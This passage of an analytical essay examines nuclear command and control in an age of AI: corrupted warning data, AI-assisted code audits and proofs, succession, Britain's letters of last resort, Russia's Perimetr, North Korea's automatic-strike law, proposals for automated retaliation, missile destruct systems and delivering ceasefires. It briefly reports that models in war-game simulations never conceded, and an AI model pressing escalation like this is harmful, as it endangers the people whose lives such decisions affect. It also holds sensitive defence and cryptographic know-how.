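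Of these attacks, AI makes it easiest to corrupt the information that leaders rely on. The attacker never has to touch the launch system, because a misled leader would give a genuine order with genuine codes. The targets include satellite-image software, intelligence databases and public news, most of which are less well protected than the launch network. The attacker can also work slowly, months before a crisis, and does not need complete success. As the earlier calculation showed, an intelligence error that raises the estimated chance of an attack to just 1 per cent can make a single satellite warning seem as likely to be real as false.

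This ranking is open to two good objections. The first is that corrupting one source may achieve nothing, since officers compare several. In November 1979 they noticed within minutes that the satellite data did not match the display. An attacker would have to make several sources match, which is much harder unless they all pass through the same software.

The other objection is that a state has little motive to fake an attack in its enemy's warning data, because it might be destroyed in response. It would have more reason to hide a real attack or block the enemy's response. Avin and Amadae give a similar example, a manipulation campaign meant to make the target less likely to respond with nuclear weapons or less willing to pay for them. A terrorist group might want to start a war between two countries, but would probably have fewer resources than a state.

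These objections make a deliberate false warning less likely, but they apply much less to accidents. A government that finds an intruder in its warning system cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying, preparing to blind the system or altering its data. Dunnmon notes that tracing an attack usually takes weeks, far longer than a crisis may allow. Dunnmon also argues that a government is more likely to answer further aggression with nuclear weapons if it believes part of its nuclear system is compromised. If AI makes break-ins easier and more common, it could increase this danger even if no attacker intends to affect a nuclear decision.

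### The defenders' case

Defenders have some advantages because they own the source code, can audit it before anyone uses it, and can redesign the parts that fail. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer cited in a statement by Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, thinks the timing is fortunate because the world is already replacing its public-key systems. Willison (2026) quotes his hope that AI will expose weak candidates now and leave people with more confidence in those that remain. Researchers found the weakness in HAWK, for example, before it became a standard.

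An AI code audit would be most useful before a new nuclear system enters service. Once the system is in use, the military may have to recertify it after each fix, and the flaw stays in the deployed software until then. Auditors would also need to run the AI inside a classified network, since sending launch software to a company's servers would give outsiders another chance to steal it. Even then, an audit would not prove that the software has no remaining flaws.

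In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program always does it. Such proofs used to take enormous effort. The one for seL4, a small operating-system core with under 10,000 lines of code, took around 20 person-years in the 2000s. AI can now write long proofs, so the effort should fall sharply, and because a computer checks each proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

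People still have to check that the engineers proved the right thing. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that checking the statement often requires human experts. A proof that a launch program accepts only valid codes would not rule out a valid code being attached to the wrong message. The proof would also hold only if the hardware worked, and in 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut off contact with 50 missiles.

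Offline secrets are the best defence against new mathematical methods of breaking ciphers. If a courier delivers a one-time code or one-time MAC key in a sealed packet, its security does not depend on factoring or lattice problems being hard, or on AES being secure. But couriers are slow, and somebody has to generate, print, store and replace the codes for every crew. Offline secrets are practical for a short message to a small number of launch centres and submarines, but not for constant video and sensor data, which need ordinary cryptography.

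Defenders should expect to replace the algorithms protecting that traffic more than once. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends planning for this because cryptography is changing faster than organisations are used to. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's list of steps begins with an inventory, since operators cannot replace cryptography they don't know they have. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also encourages hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. If a receiver requires two valid signatures and each scheme has an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken during the equipment's life, the chance that both are broken is 0.25 per cent. But a fault in either scheme would then be enough to make the receiver reject a genuine message.

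If two communication routes use processors and software from different suppliers, an attacker is less likely to find one flaw that disables both. AI could weaken this protection. If both suppliers use the same AI model to write their code, they might make the same mistakes, and if they also use it to audit the code, both audits might miss them. A military that pays for two separate designs should therefore ask which models each supplier used.

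## Who or what acts if the leader cannot

A decapitation attack, which kills the president or cuts every link to the forces, could leave hundreds of working weapons with nobody entitled to order their use. Such an attack became less hypothetical in 2026, when US and Israeli strikes killed much of Iran's leadership. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul quoted in The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, called Iran "the wake-up call" for North Korea.

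Strict negative control makes this danger worse, because the harder it is for anyone but the leader to order a launch, the more an attacker gains by killing the leader. Nuclear states have tried to solve this problem in several ways.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | What stands in for the leader's authentication | Where a human still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession (United States) | The president dies or cannot serve | The successor's legal position, and codes of their own | The successor decides whether to strike |
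| Pre-delegation (United States, from the 1950s) | An attack leaves no time or means to reach the president | Instructions the president approved in advance | A senior commander |
| Letters of last resort (Britain) | A submarine captain concludes that the government no longer exists | A handwritten letter in the submarine's safe | The prime minister in advance, then the captain and crew |
| Perimetr (Soviet Union and Russia) | Sensors detect nuclear explosions and links to the leaders fail | A senior official's earlier decision to switch the system on | That official, and probably officers in a bunker |
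| The 2022 law (North Korea) | An attack endangers the command system | Unknown, perhaps an order prepared in advance | Kim Jong Un in advance; the role of others is unclear |

### Successors and commanders

In the United States, authority over nuclear weapons passes with the presidency. The vice president is first in line, followed by the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the cabinet secretaries in a fixed order. One cabinet secretary stays away when the others join the president for events such as the State of the Union address. The vice president reportedly has a duplicate briefcase and identity card, but little is public about how a secretary further down the list would prove their identity.

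Officers also have to know that everyone higher on the list is dead or unable to serve. This was confusing even in March 1981, when there was no attack. While surgeons operated on President Reagan and Vice President George Bush flew back from Texas, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters, "I am in control here," although he was fourth in line to the presidency.

From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force always had a general aboard an airborne command post named Looking Glass, ready to take over the bombers and missiles if an attack destroyed headquarters on the ground. Like today's relay aircraft, Looking Glass made it more likely that someone could send an order, but the general also needed the authority to give one.

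President Dwight Eisenhower gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. In 1956 he approved the use of nuclear air-defence weapons against attacking aircraft. He approved a broader authorisation in 1957, and senior commanders received detailed instructions in December 1959. These commanders could order nuclear retaliation if an attack left no time for a decision by the president or a successor. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. It is not publicly known whether any such instructions are in force today.

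Instructions written in advance may not fit the attack that comes. Notes from a White House meeting in October 1968 show that the existing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. A commander who followed them could have destroyed a country that had not attacked. President Lyndon Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response.

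### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has wiped out the government. The captain's checks for this are secret, but the historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

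No British prime minister has revealed what they wrote in their letters of last resort to submarine captains. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain, and putting the submarine under an ally's command.

This arrangement works because British crews can launch without a code from shore. An American crew cannot get the captain's key without the launch message, so a letter alone would not let them launch. The British government gives up some protection against unauthorized launch in return for a deterrent that can still be used if London is destroyed.

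The captain of a hidden submarine is also under little time pressure and could spend days listening for signs of a surviving government. But the prime minister had to write the letter without knowing who would attack or why, and the captain might not know either.

### The Russian alert of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. On their screens, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to open an attack by blinding Russian radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion.

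The alert activated the briefcases that connect Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff. President Boris Yeltsin conferred with his advisers while officers tracked the rocket. Within minutes they could see that it was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. The next day Yeltsin said he had used his briefcase for the first time.

Specialists disagree about how dangerous this was. Yeltsin had political reasons to look firmly in command, and no public evidence shows that he came close to ordering a launch. But Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, counts a launch after a false alarm among the serious risks of the Russian and US arsenals.

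The episode is better evidence about the procedure, since the warning went to three people who had to discuss it before anything else could happen. In published accounts, the president then gives permission through the briefcase, and the General Staff sends the launch order. Nautilus Institute's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes a command post for the missile forces in a bunker 30 metres underground, connected to almost 6,000 officers on duty. An attack that killed the three leaders or destroyed their communication links would leave those officers waiting for an order.

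### Does Perimetr need a human?

The Soviet Union built Perimetr, also known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, for this situation. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives the best-known account, based largely on interviews with Valery Yarynich. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes Yarynich as a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces and General Staff who helped build the system. It would work roughly like this:

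1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the shock waves, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down.
5. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
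6. The people in the bunker launch command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Some descriptions leave out the people in the bunker. RAND, the US research organisation, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That could describe either a fully automatic machine or officers acting on their own after the leaders are dead. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, writes in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that Perimetr launches the command missile automatically, but his source is a general military news site. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, lists hypotheses in which computers take the final step.

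The evidence that a human takes the final step comes from people much closer to the subject. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, wrote in a 2006 post, quoted in *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a “Doomsday Machine”* (2009), that the Soviet Union "never built this automatic Doomsday Machine". *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes three officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, describes a single man with a launch button.

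Officers probably take the final step, but the evidence is thin. The accounts disagree about how many officers there are, and several depend on Yarynich, so they corroborate each other less than they appear to. Russia may also have changed the system since he worked on it. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* quotes a 2018 Russian news report that Perimetr had been modernised.

The officers may be a weak check in any case. In their bunker, they would have much the same information as the machine and, unlike Petrov in 1983, no outside source to compare it with.

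Perimetr may still have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch on a false alarm. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could turn Perimetr on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real. Thompson's Soviet sources said this was the purpose, and one of them, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the system was meant "to cool down all these hotheads". Both men had reasons to present it favourably, but their explanation accounts for why Moscow kept Perimetr secret. The secrecy is otherwise puzzling, because a system the enemy didn't know about could not deter an attack, but it could still reassure Soviet leaders.

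### North Korea's "automatic" strike

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear weapons. If an attack puts the command system in danger, the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. In *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, Davenport (2022) notes that this provision was new and interprets it as a warning against attempts to kill the leadership.

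North Korea's trigger is much broader than Perimetr's. A conventional missile that hit a command bunker might be enough, because the trigger requires neither a nuclear explosion nor Kim's death.

The meaning of "automatically" is less clear. Lee thinks the law refers to something like Perimetr, which North Korea would try to build in the long term. Ankit Panda, another specialist, thinks the wording may mean that a senior official would authorise the strike if Kim were dead, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) offers a third reading, in which Kim gives his commanders a prepared or recorded order when he fears an attack, and they carry it out without reconsidering it.

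The third reading seems most plausible. It needs no advanced technology, and the same law sets up a command organisation to assist Kim "in the whole course" from decision to execution. It also fits his political position. Naming a nuclear successor might create a rival. Giving generals discretion would require him to trust them, and he has replaced his senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather did.

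North Korea's revised constitution suggests that Kim also wants the option of passing authority to others. Under Article 89, he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" (quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture*). The equivalent article in 2023 did not mention nuclear forces. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) identifies the recipient as the Nuclear Forces Command and says the article probably makes existing plans public. The sentence on the automatic strike that some newspapers presented as a new rule in May 2026 comes from the 2022 law.

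Publicity is part of the strategy, because a threat can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. According to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026), North Korea put the new version of its constitution on a propaganda website in November 2026, after the constitution had been offline since March 2024. North Korea has not explained how an officer would know whether Kim was dead or only out of contact. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) sees signs in the country's military exercises of advanced skill in authenticating orders, but the exercises took place while Kim was alive, so they are little evidence of what would happen without him.

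### The proposal for an American system

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two US specialists in deterrence, argued in the article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" that the United States should consider an automated system of its own. They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave a president too little time to learn of an attack, assess it and decide what to do. An enemy who thought a surprise attack could prevent any response would be more tempted to try one. Lowther and McGiffin argued that a system using AI and responses chosen in advance could detect the attack and direct the forces quickly enough to remove that temptation. They have since repeated the argument in a second article.

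A system that has to respond before an incoming missile lands must act on the warning itself. Perimetr requires nuclear explosions and then silence from the leaders, so a false radar track could not set it off. A system acting on warning would have had to identify each of the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 as false.

Critics focused on this weakness. A reply in War on the Rocks called an autonomous system "a recipe for disaster" and accused the pair of exaggerating both the threat and what automation could do. In a later article there, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre pointed out that Petrov had used his understanding of the situation, which AI systems often lack, and warned that automation bias could undermine a person in the loop.

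Another common reply is that the United States has submarines that would survive a surprise attack. This is a good answer to the fear of losing the weapons, but only a partial answer to decapitation, because American crews still need a launch message. Lowther and McGiffin have identified a real gap, but more survivable command posts, better-prepared successors or limited pre-delegation could each narrow it without requiring a computer to decide whether an attack is real.

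### Are automated threats more believable?

A country might also automate its weapons to frighten others into backing down. If Russia threatened nuclear war over a small NATO member, NATO might not believe it, because carrying out the threat would invite Russia's own destruction. An article in War on the Rocks describes the economist Thomas Schelling's "little black box", a device that would respond automatically. With such a device, the leader no longer makes the decision, so an opponent has less reason to test whether the leader would carry out the threat.

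*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch the strike automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

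In the two public samples, each person saw one version. The members of parliament saw both, in random order, because there were too few to divide into groups. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers.

| Sample | Chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
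| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat Putin controlled. Schwartz and Horowitz had described the automated threat as one where a computer would make the final decision. They removed that detail from the second experiment because a real system might include an override. Automation's effect on support for defiance was then too uncertain to count as a finding.

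The results from members of parliament matter most, because these respondents are closest to the people who would decide, but those results are also the hardest to interpret. The members were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less certain of their estimates, or that an unprecedented machine would have given them a better excuse for backing down.

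Chance is a third possibility. The difference in support had a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2 per cent of the time if automation had no effect. The experiment reported three outcomes for this group. If none had a real effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look this strong is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

or 6 per cent. That is still some evidence of an effect, but it needs another sample of politicians to support it.

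In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz restate their case for a wider audience. They write that automated threats in the experiments were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Both statements are true of the first public sample. In the second, only the gain in credibility was statistically significant, and among politicians, only the increase in willingness to back down was. The article's warning that states may be tempted to automate is reasonable, but the evidence is more mixed than that summary suggests.

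Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. They see the research as a reason to prepare for an adversary that builds one. They chose Russia partly because it has not made the kind of public commitment to human control that other nuclear powers have made.

### False activation and assured retaliation

An automated system can reduce the chance of a deliberate attack while adding a chance of accidental war. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of launching by mistake on each day of a crisis. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false launch is

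1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 per cent. If the system stayed on for ten years at the same daily risk, the chance would be about 31 per cent. This is a strong reason to keep such a system off in peacetime, as the Soviet Union reportedly did with Perimetr.

Suppose also that, without the system, the country could retaliate after 90 per cent of decapitation attacks. If the system worked in nine out of ten of the remaining cases, the country could retaliate after 99 per cent. This gain matters only if it deters an attack, because retaliation cannot save the people the attack has already killed.

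If accidental and deliberate war would be equally bad, the system, to be worth having, has to reduce the chance of deliberate war by at least as much as it raises the chance of accidental war. The table shows how much deterrence that would take.

| Chance of a decapitation attack during the crisis, without the system | Share of attacks the system must deter to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | Impossible, even if it deters them all |
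| 0.5% | 60% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 5% | 6% |

Raising the chance of nuclear retaliation from 90 per cent to 99 per cent would probably deter few additional leaders. A country with few weapons and fragile communications has a stronger case, because its chance of retaliating might rise from 30 per cent to 90 per cent. But it would probably also have worse sensors. If its system launched by mistake once in 1,000 crisis days, the risk of a mistaken launch over 30 crisis days would be about 3 per cent.

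Keeping officers in the final step can greatly reduce the risk of an accidental launch while only slightly reducing the chance of retaliation. Suppose they stop nine out of ten false launches but also wrongly refuse one genuine launch in ten. The risk of an accidental launch over 30 days would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent, and the chance of retaliation from 99 to about 98 per cent. The chance of retaliation falls so little because the system matters only in the 10 per cent of attacks where the normal chain of command has failed. But if officers in a sealed bunker caught only one false launch in ten, most of the reduction in accidental risk would disappear.

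### What modern AI adds

Perimetr's known triggers are few and physical. A modern system could also use satellite images, military radio traffic, power failures and news reports. These might help it tell a nuclear explosion from an earthquake, or tell whether the government has been killed or only cut off by a broken cable. The extra inputs would also give an adversary more to tamper with.

A machine-learning trigger might also respond to a combination of events that nobody had considered, and this unpredictability would weaken the deterrent. Schelling's black box works because the other side knows exactly what will set it off and can avoid it. If NATO could not tell which aircraft movements a Russian model would classify as an attack, it might set off the system by accident. Some leaders might welcome the extra fear, but an accidental launch would endanger their own country too.

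The argument for automated threats also assumes that a computer will carry them out regardless of the consequences. That is true of a simple rule but less certain of a language model, because developers train these models to refuse some harmful requests, and several refused when Touchent asked them directly about a nuclear strike. A government could probably remove this tendency, but its opponents could not easily find out whether it had.

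The other side also cannot verify that the whole system is automated. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automation to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. The other driver can see the wheel go, but a rival state cannot see whether software is switched on or has a hidden override. A public test would show only that the system can launch a missile. A leader would have good reason to announce full automation while secretly keeping a way to stop it, and the other side would know this.

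In the experiments, the intelligence agencies had removed any doubt that the system was on. If people thought there was only a 30 per cent chance that it was on, and their fear rose in proportion to that chance, the 12.3-point gain in the first experiment would shrink to about 4 points. The risk of a false launch would stay the same, because it depends on whether the system is actually on.

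## Orders to stop, recall or disable

A president who has ordered a nuclear strike might want to stop it if the warning was false or the enemy has offered a ceasefire. An order to disable a weapon might also be needed if someone has launched a missile without permission or is about to capture a warhead. Force direction covers these cases as well as launch orders. The Department of Defense expects the command system to ensure the "authorized employment and termination" of nuclear operations under all threats. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (2020) lists, among the purposes of nuclear communications, ending a conflict before it escalates further.

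### How long a strike can be stopped

The table uses Blair's estimates of how long each force takes to launch.

| Stage | What could stop the strike | Time available after the launch order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| The president has decided, but officers have not sent the order | A word to the command centre | None, since this has to happen first |
| Land-based missile crews have the order | A termination message | About 2 to 4 minutes |
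| A submarine crew has the order | A termination message, if it reaches the submarine | About 15 to 22 minutes |
| Bombers are on their way | A recall message | Many hours, until they release their weapons |
| A missile is in flight | Nothing | None |

Suppose a president decides to cancel a launch order one minute after it goes out. If officers need two minutes to write and send the cancellation, it will arrive at minute three. By then, some land-based missiles may already have launched, though submarines would probably still be preparing to fire.

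Bombers are much easier to stop than missiles, which cannot be held at a point in flight until the order is confirmed. In the late 1950s Strategic Air Command introduced a procedure called "Fail Safe", in which bombers flew towards the Soviet Union but turned back at a set point unless they received a further order. A bomber whose radio failed would therefore return home.

### Why missiles have no self-destruct device

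Missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if a missile goes off course. According to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, quoted in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), Strategic Air Command refused to put these explosives on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets would find a way to destroy all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, an early head of the command, also worried that insiders could use such a device to "dud" the weapons.

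This fear was reasonable, since governments look for ways to disable each other's missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* describes military interest in using cyberattacks to stop an enemy's missiles before launch. A destruct receiver would give an attacker another target.

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), Frankel argued that engineers could manage this risk. In his design, sensors report every launch to a control centre. If the launch was a mistake, someone with launch authority orders the missile destroyed, and satellites relay a coded signal to it. He calculated that a transmitter in high orbit would need only about 12 watts, roughly as much as an LED light bulb.

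The code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities. Even if the missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing it. Theft is a bigger danger, so Frankel proposed dividing the codes among several centres. He also proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver once the president had irrevocably decided on war.

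That second code would not help in the hardest case, when a president has launched on a warning and needs to keep the receivers on in case the warning is false. But if the attack was real, the enemy would have every reason to use any stolen codes at that moment. Frankel accepts that nobody can reduce the risk of espionage to zero, and quotes McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, as saying, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

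### Would a destruct system prevent a war?

Supporters have two dangers in mind. One is that a renegade officer or a terrorist might launch a missile. Sam Nunn, a former US senator, proposed self-destruct devices for such cases in 2001, according to Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*. Nunn thought they would protect countries from these launches more cheaply and effectively than missile defence. Since Frankel wrote, the Navy has locked up the key that submarine captains need for a launch, which makes this danger smaller.

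von Hippel (2024), in *The Author Responds*, is more worried about a launch that the president authorises by mistake, after having less than ten minutes to decide. Coded locks can't prevent this, but a destruct system might, because a false alarm eventually exposes itself. In the earlier timeline for a 30-minute attack, the first US missiles leave at about minute 23. If no warheads have landed by minute 30, the president will soon know that the warning was false. The US missiles will still be more than 20 minutes from their targets. Today, the president could only warn the other country that they were coming.

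Allen, a retired general, and Levin, the head of a technology company, think modern encryption makes an abort signal practical. They want the Pentagon to include one in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman missiles. The signal could reach a missile for most of its flight, until the warhead re-entered the atmosphere and the hot gas around it blocked radio.

But the other country would also have seen the launch, and might fire back before the missiles were destroyed. Frankel therefore wanted the system to send the target country the position and path of each missile automatically. A signal that disarmed the warhead would be the cheapest option, but the target country could not see that it had worked. Even a conventional explosion might be a trick. Frankel suggested setting off the warhead with a very small nuclear yield high in space, where x-ray detectors could confirm it. The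 target country's government, already frightened, would then have to accept nuclear explosions overhead as a sign that the missiles were being destroyed.

A president might also launch more readily if the decision seemed reversible. For illustration, suppose the destruct system fails 10 per cent of the time. If r is the chance that the other country fires back even when the system works, the share of mistaken launches that still lead to nuclear war is

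0.1 + 0.9 × r

| Chance that the other country fires back (r) | Mistaken launches that still lead to nuclear war | Increase in mistaken launches that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 times as many |
| 30% | 37% | 2.7 times as many |
| 60% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |

Frankel doubted that a president would gamble in this way. He saw the extra 20 minutes as an advantage even for people who support launching on warning, because the added time would make that threat more believable. That is also a reason to worry, since a president is more likely to use a more believable option.

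A destruct system is probably worth having for unauthorised launches if its codes can be kept safe. Waiting to fire until enemy warheads have landed would be a simpler way to avoid mistaken launches. Von Hippel wants to remove the pressure to launch early by getting rid of land-based missiles.

The United States may already have a duty to try to disable or destroy a missile it launches by accident. Under a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union, a country whose weapon is involved in an accident must make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel searched military archives and asked former officials but found no official study of how to do this after a launch. A government could argue that it only has to try with the equipment it has, in which case the agreement would require almost nothing once a missile is in flight.

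### Making a captured weapon useless

Some US warheads can be disabled without an explosion if someone is about to capture them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes two systems. With command disablement, a person triggers a device that makes essential parts of the weapon inoperable. An active protection system detects tampering and automatically damages critical parts. Neither is fitted to every weapon.

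Many permissive action links, the coded locks on weapons, stop accepting codes after a limited number of wrong attempts, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Suppose a lock with a six-digit code allowed five tries. A thief would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code. A crew that mistyped the code 5 per cent of the time would fail all five tries only about once in three million times, if the errors were independent. The lockout would therefore rarely stop an authorised crew unless they had been sent the wrong code, in which case every try would fail.

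Public documents do not say who may order a weapon disabled. The Pentagon's instruction on controlling the use of nuclear weapons is classified, and its published summary names the president as the sole authority for using them but does not say who may disable them. It would make sense for officers near the weapon to have some authority to disable it, because attackers might reach it before Washington could answer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020) lends this some support by telling security forces not to let fear of radioactive contamination stop them from neutralising an adversary. But that instruction is about guarding weapons and doesn't show who holds the disabling codes.

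### Why an enemy would forge a stop order

A false launch order violates the "never" half of the always/never requirement, and a false order to stop or disable weapons violates the "always" half. An enemy state has little reason to forge a launch order, since the missiles might be aimed at its own cities. It has a strong reason to forge an order to stop or disable them, because every missile that stays in its silo makes attacking the United States less dangerous.

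Stop orders need codes as strong as those for launch orders. US Air Force doctrine seems to treat the two alike, since it restricts access to the means "to order or terminate" nuclear use. But a missing code can delay a genuine stop order, as happened in 1971 when staff tried to cancel a false emergency broadcast.

Crews could instead pause whenever they received a stop order, even one they could not verify. This would be fairly safe on a submarine, whose captain could wait an hour and still fire. It would be much riskier in a missile silo with warheads apparently five minutes away, because an enemy could keep the missiles on the ground by sending one fake order after another. But silo crews are also the most likely to be acting on a false warning, so they are the crews a president would most urgently need to stop.

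The best-known attempt to fake a stop order with AI was a video that seemed to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It appeared on the hacked website of the television channel Ukraine 24 on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. The fake was poor, with an odd voice and a head that did not match the body. The Ukrainian government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect a video like this, and Zelensky quickly posted a real one dismissing the fake. Facebook and YouTube removed the fake, and there is no public evidence that any unit surrendered because of it.

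A better video might have fooled more people, but this one also failed because Zelensky was alive, in contact with his army and able to reply within hours. A president in an underground shelter after a nuclear attack might not be able to reply that quickly.

American missile crews would ignore a video because they act only on coded messages. A fake broadcast could matter more where people must judge for themselves whether their government still exists. If British submarine captains really do listen for BBC Radio 4, a convincing imitation could discourage a captain from opening the prime minister's letter, although the captain's other checks might expose the fake.

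### Ending a war after nuclear strikes

A ceasefire is harder to deliver than a launch order because it has to reach everyone. Suppose ten separate units are ready to fire, and each has a 90 per cent chance of receiving a message within an hour. A launch order would reach nine of them on average, which would be enough for a devastating attack. The chance that a ceasefire order reaches all ten is only

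0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If officers repeat the message an hour later and the chances are independent, the figure rises to about 90 per cent, and to 99 per cent after a third attempt. In practice, a unit that missed the first message because of a broken antenna would probably miss the others too. The Department of Defense expects nuclear explosions to disrupt some communication links for minutes to hours. Relay aircraft could keep repeating the order to submarines, but the crews would stay silent, so nobody would know which of them had received it.

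Public testing standards focus on launching. The STRATCOM measure of crew reliability that Hayes analyses covers launch orders, but not how often crews receive and obey orders to stop. The military may test that separately, but a matching figure would be useful.

It may also be unclear who has the authority to end the war. An attack on the enemy's leaders could kill the only people able to call off its forces. A successor would have to convince their own officers, and then the enemy, that they were in charge. They would also have to cancel any later strikes the previous president had already approved.

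In 1945 Japan became the only country to have ended a war after suffering nuclear attacks. Its leaders remained divided even after both bombs, according to a US survey quoted by the U.S. Air Force. Emperor Hirohito then recorded a surrender message, and a group of army officers tried to seize the recording before it was broadcast. Hirohito sent members of the imperial family to persuade commanders overseas that the surrender order was real. Hiroo Onoda, a lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets announcing the surrender as enemy forgeries. He kept fighting until 1974, when his former commander came in person to cancel his orders.

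Unlike Onoda, a single submarine that missed a ceasefire could restart the war. In the example above, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten units misses the first message. Both governments should therefore expect an occasional late strike and agree in advance not to treat it immediately as a betrayal. A country that had just lost another city would find this very hard to accept. U.S. Air Force doctrine warns that an enemy may see an act of restraint as escalation. A pause to repair damaged communications could easily look like preparation for another attack.

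### AI after the first strikes

AI could help leaders find out what a nuclear strike has hit. The United States has sensors that report the location, altitude and yield of nuclear explosions around the world, and image-recognition software could quickly compare satellite photographs from before and after a strike. Leaders who knew that an attack had hit one naval base rather than a whole region would have less reason to respond with their full arsenal.

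Developers have many photographs of buildings damaged by earthquakes and conventional bombs, but hardly any of modern cities after a nuclear explosion. The software would probably be better at finding collapsed buildings than at judging whether a command centre inside one still worked. It could also mislead leaders if it classified every explosion after a ceasefire as a deliberate violation, because there is a high chance that one crew never received the order to stop. Officers would need to see the other possible explanations alongside the software's conclusion.

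Translation software could help two governments exchange drafts of a ceasefire quickly, even if their usual interpreters were dead or out of reach. The governments should not rely on it alone, because confusing "we will stop firing" with "we will stop firing if you withdraw" could decide whether the war continues. Translating the text back with a different model would catch some mistakes, and a short message with few conditions would leave less room for them. None of this would prove who sent the message, so the governments would still need a channel they both trusted.

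Advice on whether to accept a ceasefire is riskier. The models in Payne's games never conceded. The rules encouraged this, but it is still a good reason to test whether advisory models can recognise when a country should stop fighting, as well as whether they avoid starting a nuclear war.

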